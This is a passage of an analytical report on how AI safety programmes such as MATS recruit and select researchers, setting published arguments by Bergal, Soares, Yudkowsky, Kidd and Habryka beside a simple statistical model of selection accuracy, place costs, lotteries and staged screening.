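The most practical reply came from someone who ran about eight retreats for around 60 people in 2022 and 2023. This organiser accepts that a few people produce most of the progress and that nobody should water down the message, but still favours spreading the ideas widely. The organiser argues that finding the best people is error-prone and takes a lot of resources, while spreading ideas can take few. Even very good people may never come across the right arguments if only a chosen few hear them, and capable people who lack confidence can lose faith in their sound views when everyone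 around them is misinformed.

The organiser got a good sense of how well at least half of the guests understood the main ideas of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Only two had a firm grasp, at most about 7% of those assessed. With so few people, the true rate among similar guests could be from under 1% to over 20%. The low number may reflect poor teaching as much as scarce talent, because the organiser was measuring knowledge, which people can acquire, and thinks introductory courses often teach the core ideas badly.

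### Bergal's case for capacity-building

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) draws almost the opposite conclusion from Ngo. Bergal works on the team that funds capacity-building (roughly, fieldbuilding) at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. Bergal has therefore seen an unusually wide range of projects, but is also judging the team's own work.

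Bergal argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution, and that doing so takes little time. Bergal concludes that many of the people who narrowly get hired at the larger safety organisations would achieve more by starting capacity-building organisations or joining them early.

With a heavy tail, the multiplier depends greatly on who does the recruiting. In the imaginary heavy-tailed field, an ordinary researcher who gives up a year's work to bring in one average newcomer loses 10 units. The newcomer adds 28 units a year and so makes up the loss in about four months. If the field's best researcher gave up the year instead, the newcomer would need 36 years to make up the loss. This fits Bergal's advice, which concerns marginal hires and not the field's leading scientists. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist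 at the safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that capacity-building is underrated but wants active researchers to do more of it too. For a leading researcher, doing more makes sense only if the work takes little time or attracts people far better than average.

Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each named the four most important influences on their career path, without a list to choose from. 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%, effective altruism conferences with 12% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing with 11%.

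Recruiting organisations supplied some of the respondents, and they may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. Bergal acknowledges both problems and adds that the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. The survey also can't show who would have entered the field anyway, or whether the most exceptional respondents depended on outreach as much as the others.

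Individual stories show that some prominent researchers needed help. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. A career-advice call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore safety work before he felt sure about it. Marius Hobbhahn received a book about the dangers of AI in his first week at university, and says that Apollo Research, which he founded, would not exist without MATS. Bergal picked these examples, so they can't show how common such cases are, but they are evidence against the claim that the best people never need outreach.

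Recruiting can also backfire. In a reply to Kidd, a former recruiter described spending much of 2018 to 2020 on workshops meant to draw people into AI safety. The workshops' clearest effect on any one participant was that someone who didn't work in machine learning took it up and joined OpenAI to make its models more capable. The recruiter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm.

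One reply to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* takes the same worry much further, arguing that if early efforts to raise concern about AI led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, then capacity-building has probably done more harm than good. Bergal answers that those efforts also deserve credit for the whole movement to reduce catastrophic risk, and that new recruits will accelerate AI much less now that so many people and so much money are involved. Both sides are guessing at what would have happened without those efforts. But if a few founders can outweigh thousands of ordinary recruits, the net effect of capacity-building depends on a handful of careers that a survey of typical participants would miss.

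### Whether researchers "stack"

Nate Soares, who has led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that adding excellent people would solve the alignment problem much sooner. He doubts that researchers "stack", meaning that a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He observed that each newcomer able to lead alignment research pursued a new direction. Helpers could perhaps double a leader's speed, but leaders did not speed each other up. Soares had tried several ways of getting leaders to work in one direction, and all had failed.

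Soares illustrates the danger with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years. Adding leaders then saves no time. Several readers replied that some approaches would surely take less time than others, so trying more of them raises the chance that one succeeds early. The table compares Soares's model with two alternatives in which a single leader would also need 30 years on average.

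| Leaders, each with a separate approach | Every approach takes exactly 30 years | Success can come at any time | At least 10 years, then at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 30 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 4 months | 10.2 years |

In the middle model, an approach is equally likely to succeed in any year, however long its leader has worked on it. One reader pointed out that the expected wait is then 30/n years for n leaders, the same as if their work had stacked perfectly. The last column is probably the most realistic. There, new leaders still help a great deal at first, but the wait can't fall below the minimum time that any approach needs.

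Most approaches may never succeed. If each has an independent 5% chance, ten approaches give a 40% chance that at least one works, and 50 give a 92% chance. But approaches can share a fatal assumption, and then their chances are not independent and further attempts add much less. This is a reason for recruiters to look for people who think differently from those already in the field.

Soares thinks the failure to stack is natural in a young field. Others blame the field's incentives. One reader noted that university researchers have to build on earlier work to publish, while the online forums where much alignment research appeared rewarded people for inventing their own frameworks. Another had the opposite worry, that many newcomers have their own ideas but believe they must fit into someone else's programme to get paid. But Soares was describing people who lead new lines of theory, and experimental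 work is easier to divide among researchers, as the backlog of experiments at AI companies suggests.

### Yudkowsky on proven geniuses

If the field needs people who can open a new direction, it could try to hire those who have already done so elsewhere. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that this would not work. He was among the first people to warn of these dangers and spent years trying to train successors. He denies that anyone could pay well-known geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great work on alignment, for three reasons:

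- They proved themselves where they could quickly find out whether an idea was right, and might do worse without such feedback.
- They chose fields where their talent would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere.
- Whatever makes someone good at alignment is rare, so any particular genius probably lacks it.

The last reason, rarity, is weaker than it looks. Success is unlikely for any one genius, but a recruiter only needs to know whether geniuses have better chances than other candidates. Yudkowsky concedes that highly talented people have better chances, especially if they are in their twenties, truly interested and well read in the subject. He also imagines a better-prepared world in which half the people going into string theory worked on alignment instead "and made real progress there". He therefore seems to accept that talent for physics can carry over to alignment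 if people start early enough and have the right motivation.

The point about feedback is stronger. Mathematicians can check a proof, but no experiment today can confirm that a method will control a system far more capable than any that exists. Yudkowsky adds that neither the geniuses nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad without his help. Researchers who compared research proposals often disagreed, which gives his claim some support. But the claim is almost impossible to test, because he would not trust most of the people who might judge the results. It also applies less to work with quick feedback, such as trying to break a safeguard on a current model.

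Yudkowsky does not conclude that the field should recruit broadly. He thinks it can't recognise real progress, so a billion dollars would mostly buy noise that drowns out the little good work. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a shorter version last updated in May 2025, omits the passage about geniuses but keeps this claim. In the original, he is somewhat more hopeful about promising large prizes, to be awarded after good work is done. Anyone could compete for them, and no one would have to predict who will succeed, but judges would still have to recognise good work.

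### More applicants per place

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025), who co-leads MATS, is far more optimistic about filtering. He wants the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years. By his figures, applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year, but the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold, which would make the field about six times as large after eight years. He argues that if good ideas are scarce, the field should try more ideas. He expects growth to increase total impact even if the average quality of researchers falls, because grantmakers and selective programmes can keep their standards high.

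Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong and has long judged grant applications, replied that they can't. People who want the field's money and status, and think they deserve them, will learn to look like good candidates. As more of them do this, references, publications and test scores become less informative. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people aim for it.

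Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort and felt little pressure from rejected applicants, and he pointed to the program's falling admission rate. This did not reassure Habryka, who thought that more competition for each place gives people a reason to game the process.

A lower admission rate should still improve the intake unless gaming is severe. Suppose scores and ability both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5. The average person admitted is then 0.55 standard deviations above the average applicant when a programme admits 33%, as MATS did in 2022, and 1.06 when it admits 4.3%, as MATS did in 2025. Gaming would have to lower the correlation to about 0.26 to cancel the gain. The gain would also disappear if the average applicant's ability fell by half a standard deviation, which may be more likely. One participant pointed out that the early cohorts drew on people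 who had cared about AI safety for years, most of whom have already applied.

Kidd and Habryka also disagree about whether the fellows improved. Kidd said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had consistently improved. Habryka thought that the typical fellow had become steadily worse, and that half of them could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. The ratings support neither account, since MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows no steady rise or fall in the cohorts that had finished by then. Higher coding scores are also weak evidence of improvement, since they did not predict mentors' ratings among fellows.

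Much of the dispute is about what makes a good fellow. Kidd replied that mentors now want people who can run experiments and that fellows can learn strategy later. Habryka cares more about whether fellows understand the danger and want to reduce it, because an early-career programme has little control over what its alumni do next. Both could be right about what they saw if fellows have become better at experiments and worse at explaining why the experiments matter.

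Simon Lermen was a fellow in the fourth cohort, in summer 2023, and the eighth, in summer 2025. He met some people in the eighth who seemed never to have thought about the threat to human survival, but he believes that most were very concerned about it. He remembers more very incompetent people in the fourth, but also more who impressed him a great deal. Overall, he guesses that quality fell slightly.

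To explain this, another reader suggested that early applicants, who came out of interest in an obscure subject, may have been worse on average than people selected for coding skill but more varied, with more of them at the very top. A cohort with a lower average can contain more exceptional people if the spread is wide enough. The reader described the idea as about 80% armchair reasoning.

The available records neither confirm nor refute it. MATS advertised more widely for the summer 2023 cohort and expected average applicant quality to fall somewhat, but when it reported this, the advertising had not yet brought a large influx of applicants. Its published comparison of ratings starts two cohorts later. The middle half of those ratings spanned 1.7 points in the sixth cohort, 1.2 in the eighth and 1.5 in the ninth, so the spread did not narrow steadily. The rating scale is also too short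 to show how far the best fellows stood above the rest. Lermen had two years less experience when he met the earlier group, so he may have been easier to impress.

Lermen would add a test without internet access, in which applicants explain, for example, why a trained system might come to seek power. This would identify people who have thought about the problem, though applicants could soon learn the expected answers. Others objected that people can do useful work, such as building research tools, without believing in the danger. Fellows' careers benefit most from projects with visible results, so one mentor instead chose people who seemed content to spend the whole programme thinking. Applicants can game a single score more easily than a group of mentors who select in such different ways. Together, these mentors may also admit a wider range of people without increasing the number admitted.

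## How selective to be, given the tail and the accuracy of selection

How many people a programme should admit depends on how heavy the tail is and how accurately the programme can judge applicants. A simple model, devised for this report rather than taken from published work, illustrates how the two combine. Its numbers are only as reliable as its assumptions.

### A model of selection

Suppose impact in the applicant pool is log-normal, and the standard deviation of log impact is σ. Selectors give each applicant a score s, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and has correlation r with log impact. The programme admits everyone who scores above a cut-off z.

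An applicant's expected impact follows in three steps:

1. Among applicants with the same score s, the logarithm of impact still follows a bell curve. Its mean is rσs above the pool's mean. Its variance is σ²(1 − r²), the part of the spread that the score doesn't explain.
2. The average of a log-normal quantity is exp(mean + half the variance). These applicants therefore average exp(rσs + σ²(1 − r²)/2), while the whole pool averages exp(σ²/2).
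3. Dividing the first average by the second gives exp(rσs − r²σ²/2). A person exactly at the cut-off is therefore worth exp(rσz − r²σ²/2) times the average applicant.

To find the share of the pool's total impact that the admitted people hold, multiply this value by the density of the bell curve at s, which is proportional to exp(−s²/2), and add up over all scores above z. The exponents combine neatly:

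rσs − r²σ²/2 − s²/2 = −(s − rσ)²/2

The product is another bell curve, centred at rσ instead of 0. The fraction of it above z is Φ(rσ − z), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below x.

Both results depend on r and σ only through their product. If r is zero, the admitted people's share of the impact equals their share of the pool, however heavy the tail is, so a heavy tail alone is no reason to admit more people or fewer. When the score is informative, a heavier tail concentrates more of the impact among high scorers, which makes careful selection more valuable.

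Unpredictable luck also doesn't change the product rσ, because it widens the spread of impact and weakens the correlation by the same factor. rσ can't exceed the log deviation of the lasting differences between people. Among long-serving physicists, that deviation was a little over 0.8, counting both Q and the number of papers, though applicants probably vary more.

### What more places would add

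MATS made offers to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort, according to its *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. If MATS had selected by a single score, the cut-off would have been 1.6 standard deviations above the mean.

| r | σ | rσ | Impact held by the 120 admitted | Person at the cut-off, relative to the average applicant | What another 120 places would add, relative to the first 120 |
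|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 5.5% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 10% | 1.5 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 14% | 2.0 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 27% | 3.0 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 50% | 3.6 | 29% |

Most panels probably achieve an r below 0.5, so the upper rows look more realistic than the last. In those rows, doubling the programme would add between half and four fifths as much impact as the original places do.

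Whether the extra 120 people should get places depends on their own average and the cost of a place, not on how good the first 120 are, so the last column is easy to misread. When rσ is 1.6, the extra people average 2.7 times the average applicant. That is far below the 9.2 times for the first 120, but above the 1.8 times for the extra people when rσ is 0.5.

### What a place costs

Let c be the cost of a place, measured in units of the average applicant's impact. The programme should keep admitting people until the last person admitted is worth c, which puts the cut-off at z = ln(c)/(rσ) + rσ/2. The table shows the share of applicants above that cut-off.

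| Cost of a place | rσ = 0.5 | rσ = 1.0 | rσ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 58% | 36% |
| 1 | 40% | 31% | 21% |
| 2 | 5% | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.5% | 7% |

A heavy tail always makes accurate selection more valuable, but it doesn't always call for a smaller programme. If places are cheap, a heavier tail or a more accurate selection score means admitting fewer people. If a place costs two or three times what the average applicant contributes, either change can mean admitting more, because more applicants are then expected to contribute more than their place costs. A programme with expensive places and an inaccurate score should admit hardly anyone.

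A MATS fellow's stipend and computing on a technical project can cost more than $60,000 over 12 weeks, not including housing, meals and travel.

Each place also takes up a mentor's time. In one research group listed in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and often for two or three. Over 12 weeks that is 12 to 36 hours, at most about 2% of the mentor's working year. If the mentor has 25 times the yearly impact of an average applicant, that time is worth at most about half a year of an average applicant's work. If the fellowship adds the equivalent of one year to a fellow's career, a fellow with twice the average impact adds two years of an average applicant's work. On these guesses, the mentor's time is well spent. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring needs, confirms that good mentors are scarce. A larger programme may therefore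 have to use weaker ones, which would lower the value of every place it adds.

A programme should compare the cost of a place with the impact that the place adds. Some of the strongest applicants would do well without the programme, so admitting them may add less than their total impact suggests. That narrows the gap in added impact between people far above the cut-off and people just below it, which favours a somewhat larger intake.

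The time it takes to identify exceptional people weakens the case for recruiting broadly. If exceptional ability takes three years to show, a field that has ten years to solve its problem gets seven years of work from the people it identifies, while a field that has five gets two. Someone also has to support the whole cohort during those three years. A field with little time therefore has more reason to recruit people whose ability is already visible, including established researchers from other fields.

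Although c sets a standard of quality, a programme should look at each pool before it sets its bar. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, simulated 100 candidates for ten places while the average quality of the pool drifted unnoticed. Taking the ten highest scores always captured 96% of the quality that a perfect selector would have found. A bar set in advance captured 64% to 85%, mostly because places stayed empty. However, filling every place from a truly weak pool is also wasteful.

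### If the tail follows a power law

A power law gives results similar to those in the table unless its tail is very heavy. Under a perfect selector, the top fraction q of the pool accounts for q^(1 − 1/α) of the impact. With α = 2, the best 120 of 2,200 people account for 23%, and the next 120 add 41% as much, close to the 27% and 49% in the table for rσ = 1. With α = 1.16, the best 120 account for 67%, and the next 120 add only 10% as much. An extremely heavy tail is therefore a strong argument for a small programme, provided that selectors can recognise the people in the tail.

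### If the score works only at the bottom

The model assumes that the score is equally informative at every level. Max Daniel, co-author of the 2021 review of performance differences, has described a case in which a lottery would do better than a selection method that predicts well for the bottom 90% of people but favours typical candidates over potential outliers. That method yields people near the median, while a lottery yields the average, which is 7.4 times the median when σ = 2.

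However, a selection method has to be very bad to do worse than a lottery. In the imaginary heavy-tailed field, suppose a panel always rejects the one exceptional researcher but recognises the nine strong ones. If it admits ten people, it gets 910 units, compared with an average of 280 from a lottery. The lottery does better only if the panel also can't tell strong researchers from ordinary ones.

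A milder possibility is that the score identifies the worst half of the applicants but doesn't distinguish among the rest. The programme should then choose at random from the better half, and each place would be worth the same on average until all 1,100 of them are admitted. This would strongly favour broad admission, because the extra 120 people would be as good on average as the first 120. But each place would be worth at most twice as much as in a lottery among all applicants.

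MATS's records fit this only in part. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* reports that mentors ranked 28% to 38% of applicants in each of the three highest-scoring tenths of the final stage, so the score still helped a little near the top. But the same figures are evidence against the strict minimum score that MATS recommends. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest, and a minimum at the 40th percentile would have excluded 33 of the 130 people they ranked. Some of those 33 may have reached the final stage by special routes, but applying a minimum to everyone would still risk excluding people mentors would rank.

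### If applicants game the score

When applicants game the selection test, r falls. If it halves from 0.5 to 0.25 at σ = 1, the 120 people admitted account for 9% of the pool's impact instead of 14%. Another 120 places then add 85% as much impact as the first 120 instead of 72%, but only because gaming has made the first 120 a weaker group. Gaming is therefore a poor argument for admitting more people, and a better one for using a test that is harder to fake.

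AI has already made written applications less informative in another job market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their proposals to the job, and those workers were more likely to complete it. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted completion. When Galdin and Silbert removed the written signal from their estimated model of the earlier market, employers in the model hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

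Research fellowships can judge applicants on more than a short proposal. When MATS gave applicants a test of research taste, those it flagged for misusing AI tools scored high, but mentors rarely ranked them. This is somewhat reassuring about the later stages of selection, but less so about any stage that selects on a score alone.

### If some entrants do harm

The model has no negative values. MATS answered three concerns about harm in 2023, and each changes the calculation in a different way.

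If there are too few jobs, a place is worth less, because some fellows will only displace others. MATS replied to this concern by saying that alumni also create jobs, and pointed to three who had started teams or organisations that hired people. It also counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more safety-relevant work there.

If fellows dilute the field's thinking, as some worry, each entrant does some harm that their research must outweigh, which raises the bar for admission. MATS responded to this concern by having each fellow argue for their plan a month into the programme, describing the danger they were addressing and how their project would reduce it. It also housed members of different research groups together so that they would hear other views.

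In a heavy-tailed field, the most serious concern is that some recruits will end up in capabilities work. MATS estimated that one more median fellow in safety is worth 5 to 10 more median researchers who make AI more capable. If so, and if one fellow in ten ended up in capabilities work, the harm would cancel only 1% to 2% of the good. But this estimate compares medians, and the total good and harm depend on averages. If σ is 1 for the good that people do and 2 for the harm, the average safety fellow is worth only 1.1 to 2.2 average capabilities researchers, and the same one fellow in ten would cancel 5% to 10% of the good.

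Selecting better for ability does not solve the problem of recruits who will do harm, because those recruits will be more able too, so selectors have to judge motivation separately. MATS relied partly on deterring people who didn't care about safety, by paying less than an industry internship and asking demanding questions about AI risk. It also argued that most fellows would have gone into machine learning anyway.

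### Wide outreach or more places

The table compares several policies for the same 2,200 applicants. Each figure is the share of the original pool's total impact that the admitted people would account for.

| Policy | rσ = 0.5 | rσ = 1.0 | rσ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 120 at random | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Draw 120 at random from the higher-scoring half | 7.5% | 9% | 10% |
| Admit the top 60 and draw 60 from the next 180 | 13% | 25% | 46% |
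| Admit the top 120 | 14% | 27% | 50% |
| Attract 2,200 more applicants and admit the top 120 | 15% | 36% | 75% |
| Admit the top 240 | 23% | 41% | 64% |

Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* defends wide outreach with strict admission. This policy improves a cohort of fixed size by 15% to 50% if the new applicants are as good as the old ones. It beats doubling the number of places only when rσ is high, but it needs no extra mentors or jobs, so it may be the better choice even when it adds less.

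Outreach takes time from the applicants who are rejected. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, a notice for Nanda's research group, asks applicants for a research task that takes 12 to 20 hours. A thousand rejected applicants would together spend roughly 7 to 11 working years on such a task, though they may learn something from it. This is a reason to start selection with a short stage.

### Cheap first stages with later cuts

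Nanda's group selects in stages. About 32 people go from the research task to a five-week paid online programme, and about eight of them continue to 12 weeks in person. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda reports that five of eight earlier fellows had minimal experience in the subfield and were doing very well halfway through. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* includes 14 people who had trained with Nanda but whose application scores were too low for the final stage. Mentors ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's separate process. This may be because seeing people work reveals ability that applications don't show, or because mentors prefer people they know.

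*Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) treats tiered hiring as a problem of buying information, in which later stages cost more and reveal more about applicants. In simulations with data from a large computer science graduate programme, its methods led to better choices than the existing process or cost less.

Suppose, in the model, that a programme gives the 480 highest-scoring applicants a four-week trial and keeps 120 of them for another eight weeks. The application score has an r of 0.5, trial performance has an r of 0.6 with independent errors, and the final decision uses both. Those 120 people account for 17% of the pool's impact at σ = 1 and 39% at σ = 2, compared with 14% and 27% without the trial.

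But this takes as many person-weeks as 240 full fellowships, which would hold 23% and 41%. Trials are therefore worthwhile if jobs or final places are scarce, or if a trial week costs much less than a fellowship week, as it may online. Otherwise, admitting more people to the full programme is better.

Adding a stage can make selection worse. In *Dynamic screening*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) give an example of a programme with places for 5% of candidates. Choosing the top 5% on one test produced better people on average than passing the top 10% to a more accurate test and choosing half of them on that test alone. The two-stage process had to lower the bar on the first test so that the second test could narrow the field, and it then ignored the first scores. The example also assumes that test errors have a fixed limit, so that a very high score is nearly conclusive, which is rarely the case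 when assessing people. Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that many mild cuts approach perfect selection, even if every stage is equally accurate. Ten stages that each pass 75% of candidates leave 5.6%. A programme with only two stages should combine the scores from both.

### Lotteries

Several research funders use partial lotteries, including New Zealand's Health Research Council (since 2013) and the Swiss National Science Foundation (since 2019). In a common design, the funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws lots among those in between.

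A lottery can't raise expected impact if selectors know how their scores relate to quality, because a lottery's expected result is an average over the choices it might make, and an average can't exceed the best of those choices. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves this in general.

Their case for lotteries applies to selectors who can't estimate how likely they are to choose wrongly. Suppose a selector has one place, two applicants and no idea which is better. In the worst case, the selector picks the weaker one. A coin toss guarantees a 50% chance of picking the better one, which protects against the worst case but doesn't improve the average result.

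A lottery would also let the programme compare admitted and rejected applicants fairly. No AI safety programme has published such a comparison. In the policy table, admitting the top 60 and drawing the other 60 by lottery from the next 180 lowers the cohort's expected impact by only 5% to 7%. Drawing all 120 from the better half of the pool would lower it by 44% to 79%, so the lottery should cover only a narrow band of applicants.

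The edges of the band remain arbitrary. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) reports that changing one review by one point can shift an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under existing lottery designs. It proposes making that chance rise gradually with the score. With an ordinary cut-off, though, the same one-point change can turn certain rejection into certain admission.

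A lottery before review might help overloaded selectors. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models scientists who let a lottery discard some of their papers so that reviewers have fewer to read. The lottery improves quality when reviews are very noisy and otherwise loses good papers. If a fellowship discarded a fifth of its 2,200 applications at random, the selection model suggests that r would have to rise only from 0.50 to 0.53 at σ = 1 to make up for the loss. Many applicants would still reasonably resent being rejected without anyone reading their application.

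### Reserved places for unusual candidates

If all reviewers share a prejudice against some kind of applicant, adding reviewers won't remove it. In Arbuzov's model, twelve reviewers whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias about as much as 1.1 independent reviewers would. A programme could instead reserve a few places for people its usual process undervalues.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when reserving a place for an undervalued group raises the total quality of those selected. In their model, potential follows the same power law in two groups, but a committee divides its estimate for everyone in one group by a fixed factor. The rule requires at least one finalist from that group. With two finalists, equally large groups and α = 2, their formula implies that the rule raises expected quality if the committee undervalues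 the group by a factor of more than about 1.85. If the group is less than a quarter as large as the other, the rule never helps with two finalists, though it can with more. Reserving a place therefore makes sense for a large, badly undervalued group, but not for every minority.

Selectors may also judge applicants with unusual backgrounds less accurately, even if they don't undervalue them on average. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies groups whose scores differ in accuracy, and proves that a quota in the first of two stages can improve the final selection. But if selectors admit few people and rank them by score without adjusting for noise, the group with noisier scores gets too many places, because more of its members score very high by chance. A quota would then protect the applicants who are easier to judge.

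Another way to reserve places is a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer admit a candidate whom the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. It compared ways to fill hypothetical extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted each year. Papers chosen for the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic. The latter did about as well as papers drawn at random.

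This is good evidence that average scores remain useful below the cut-off, and that one high score adds little to them. It is weak evidence about exceptional work, because a paper with a hundred times the usual citations barely raises an average of percentiles. Wang also had only the reviewers' scores, and a reviewer with only one golden ticket might use it more carefully than they give high scores.

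A special route can also rely on a different kind of evidence. MATS let 14 applicants with excellent coding scores into the final stage although their overall scores were too low. Mentors ranked five of them but none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest overall scores. The coding route thus found people whom mentors wanted while adding few applicants to the final stage. Another route, based on a language model's recommendations, did worse. Mentors ranked 11% of the 118 people it added, compared with 19% of everyone in the final stage. It is unclear whether the people admitted for their coding scores become better researchers, since those scores did not predict mentors' ratings in earlier cohorts.
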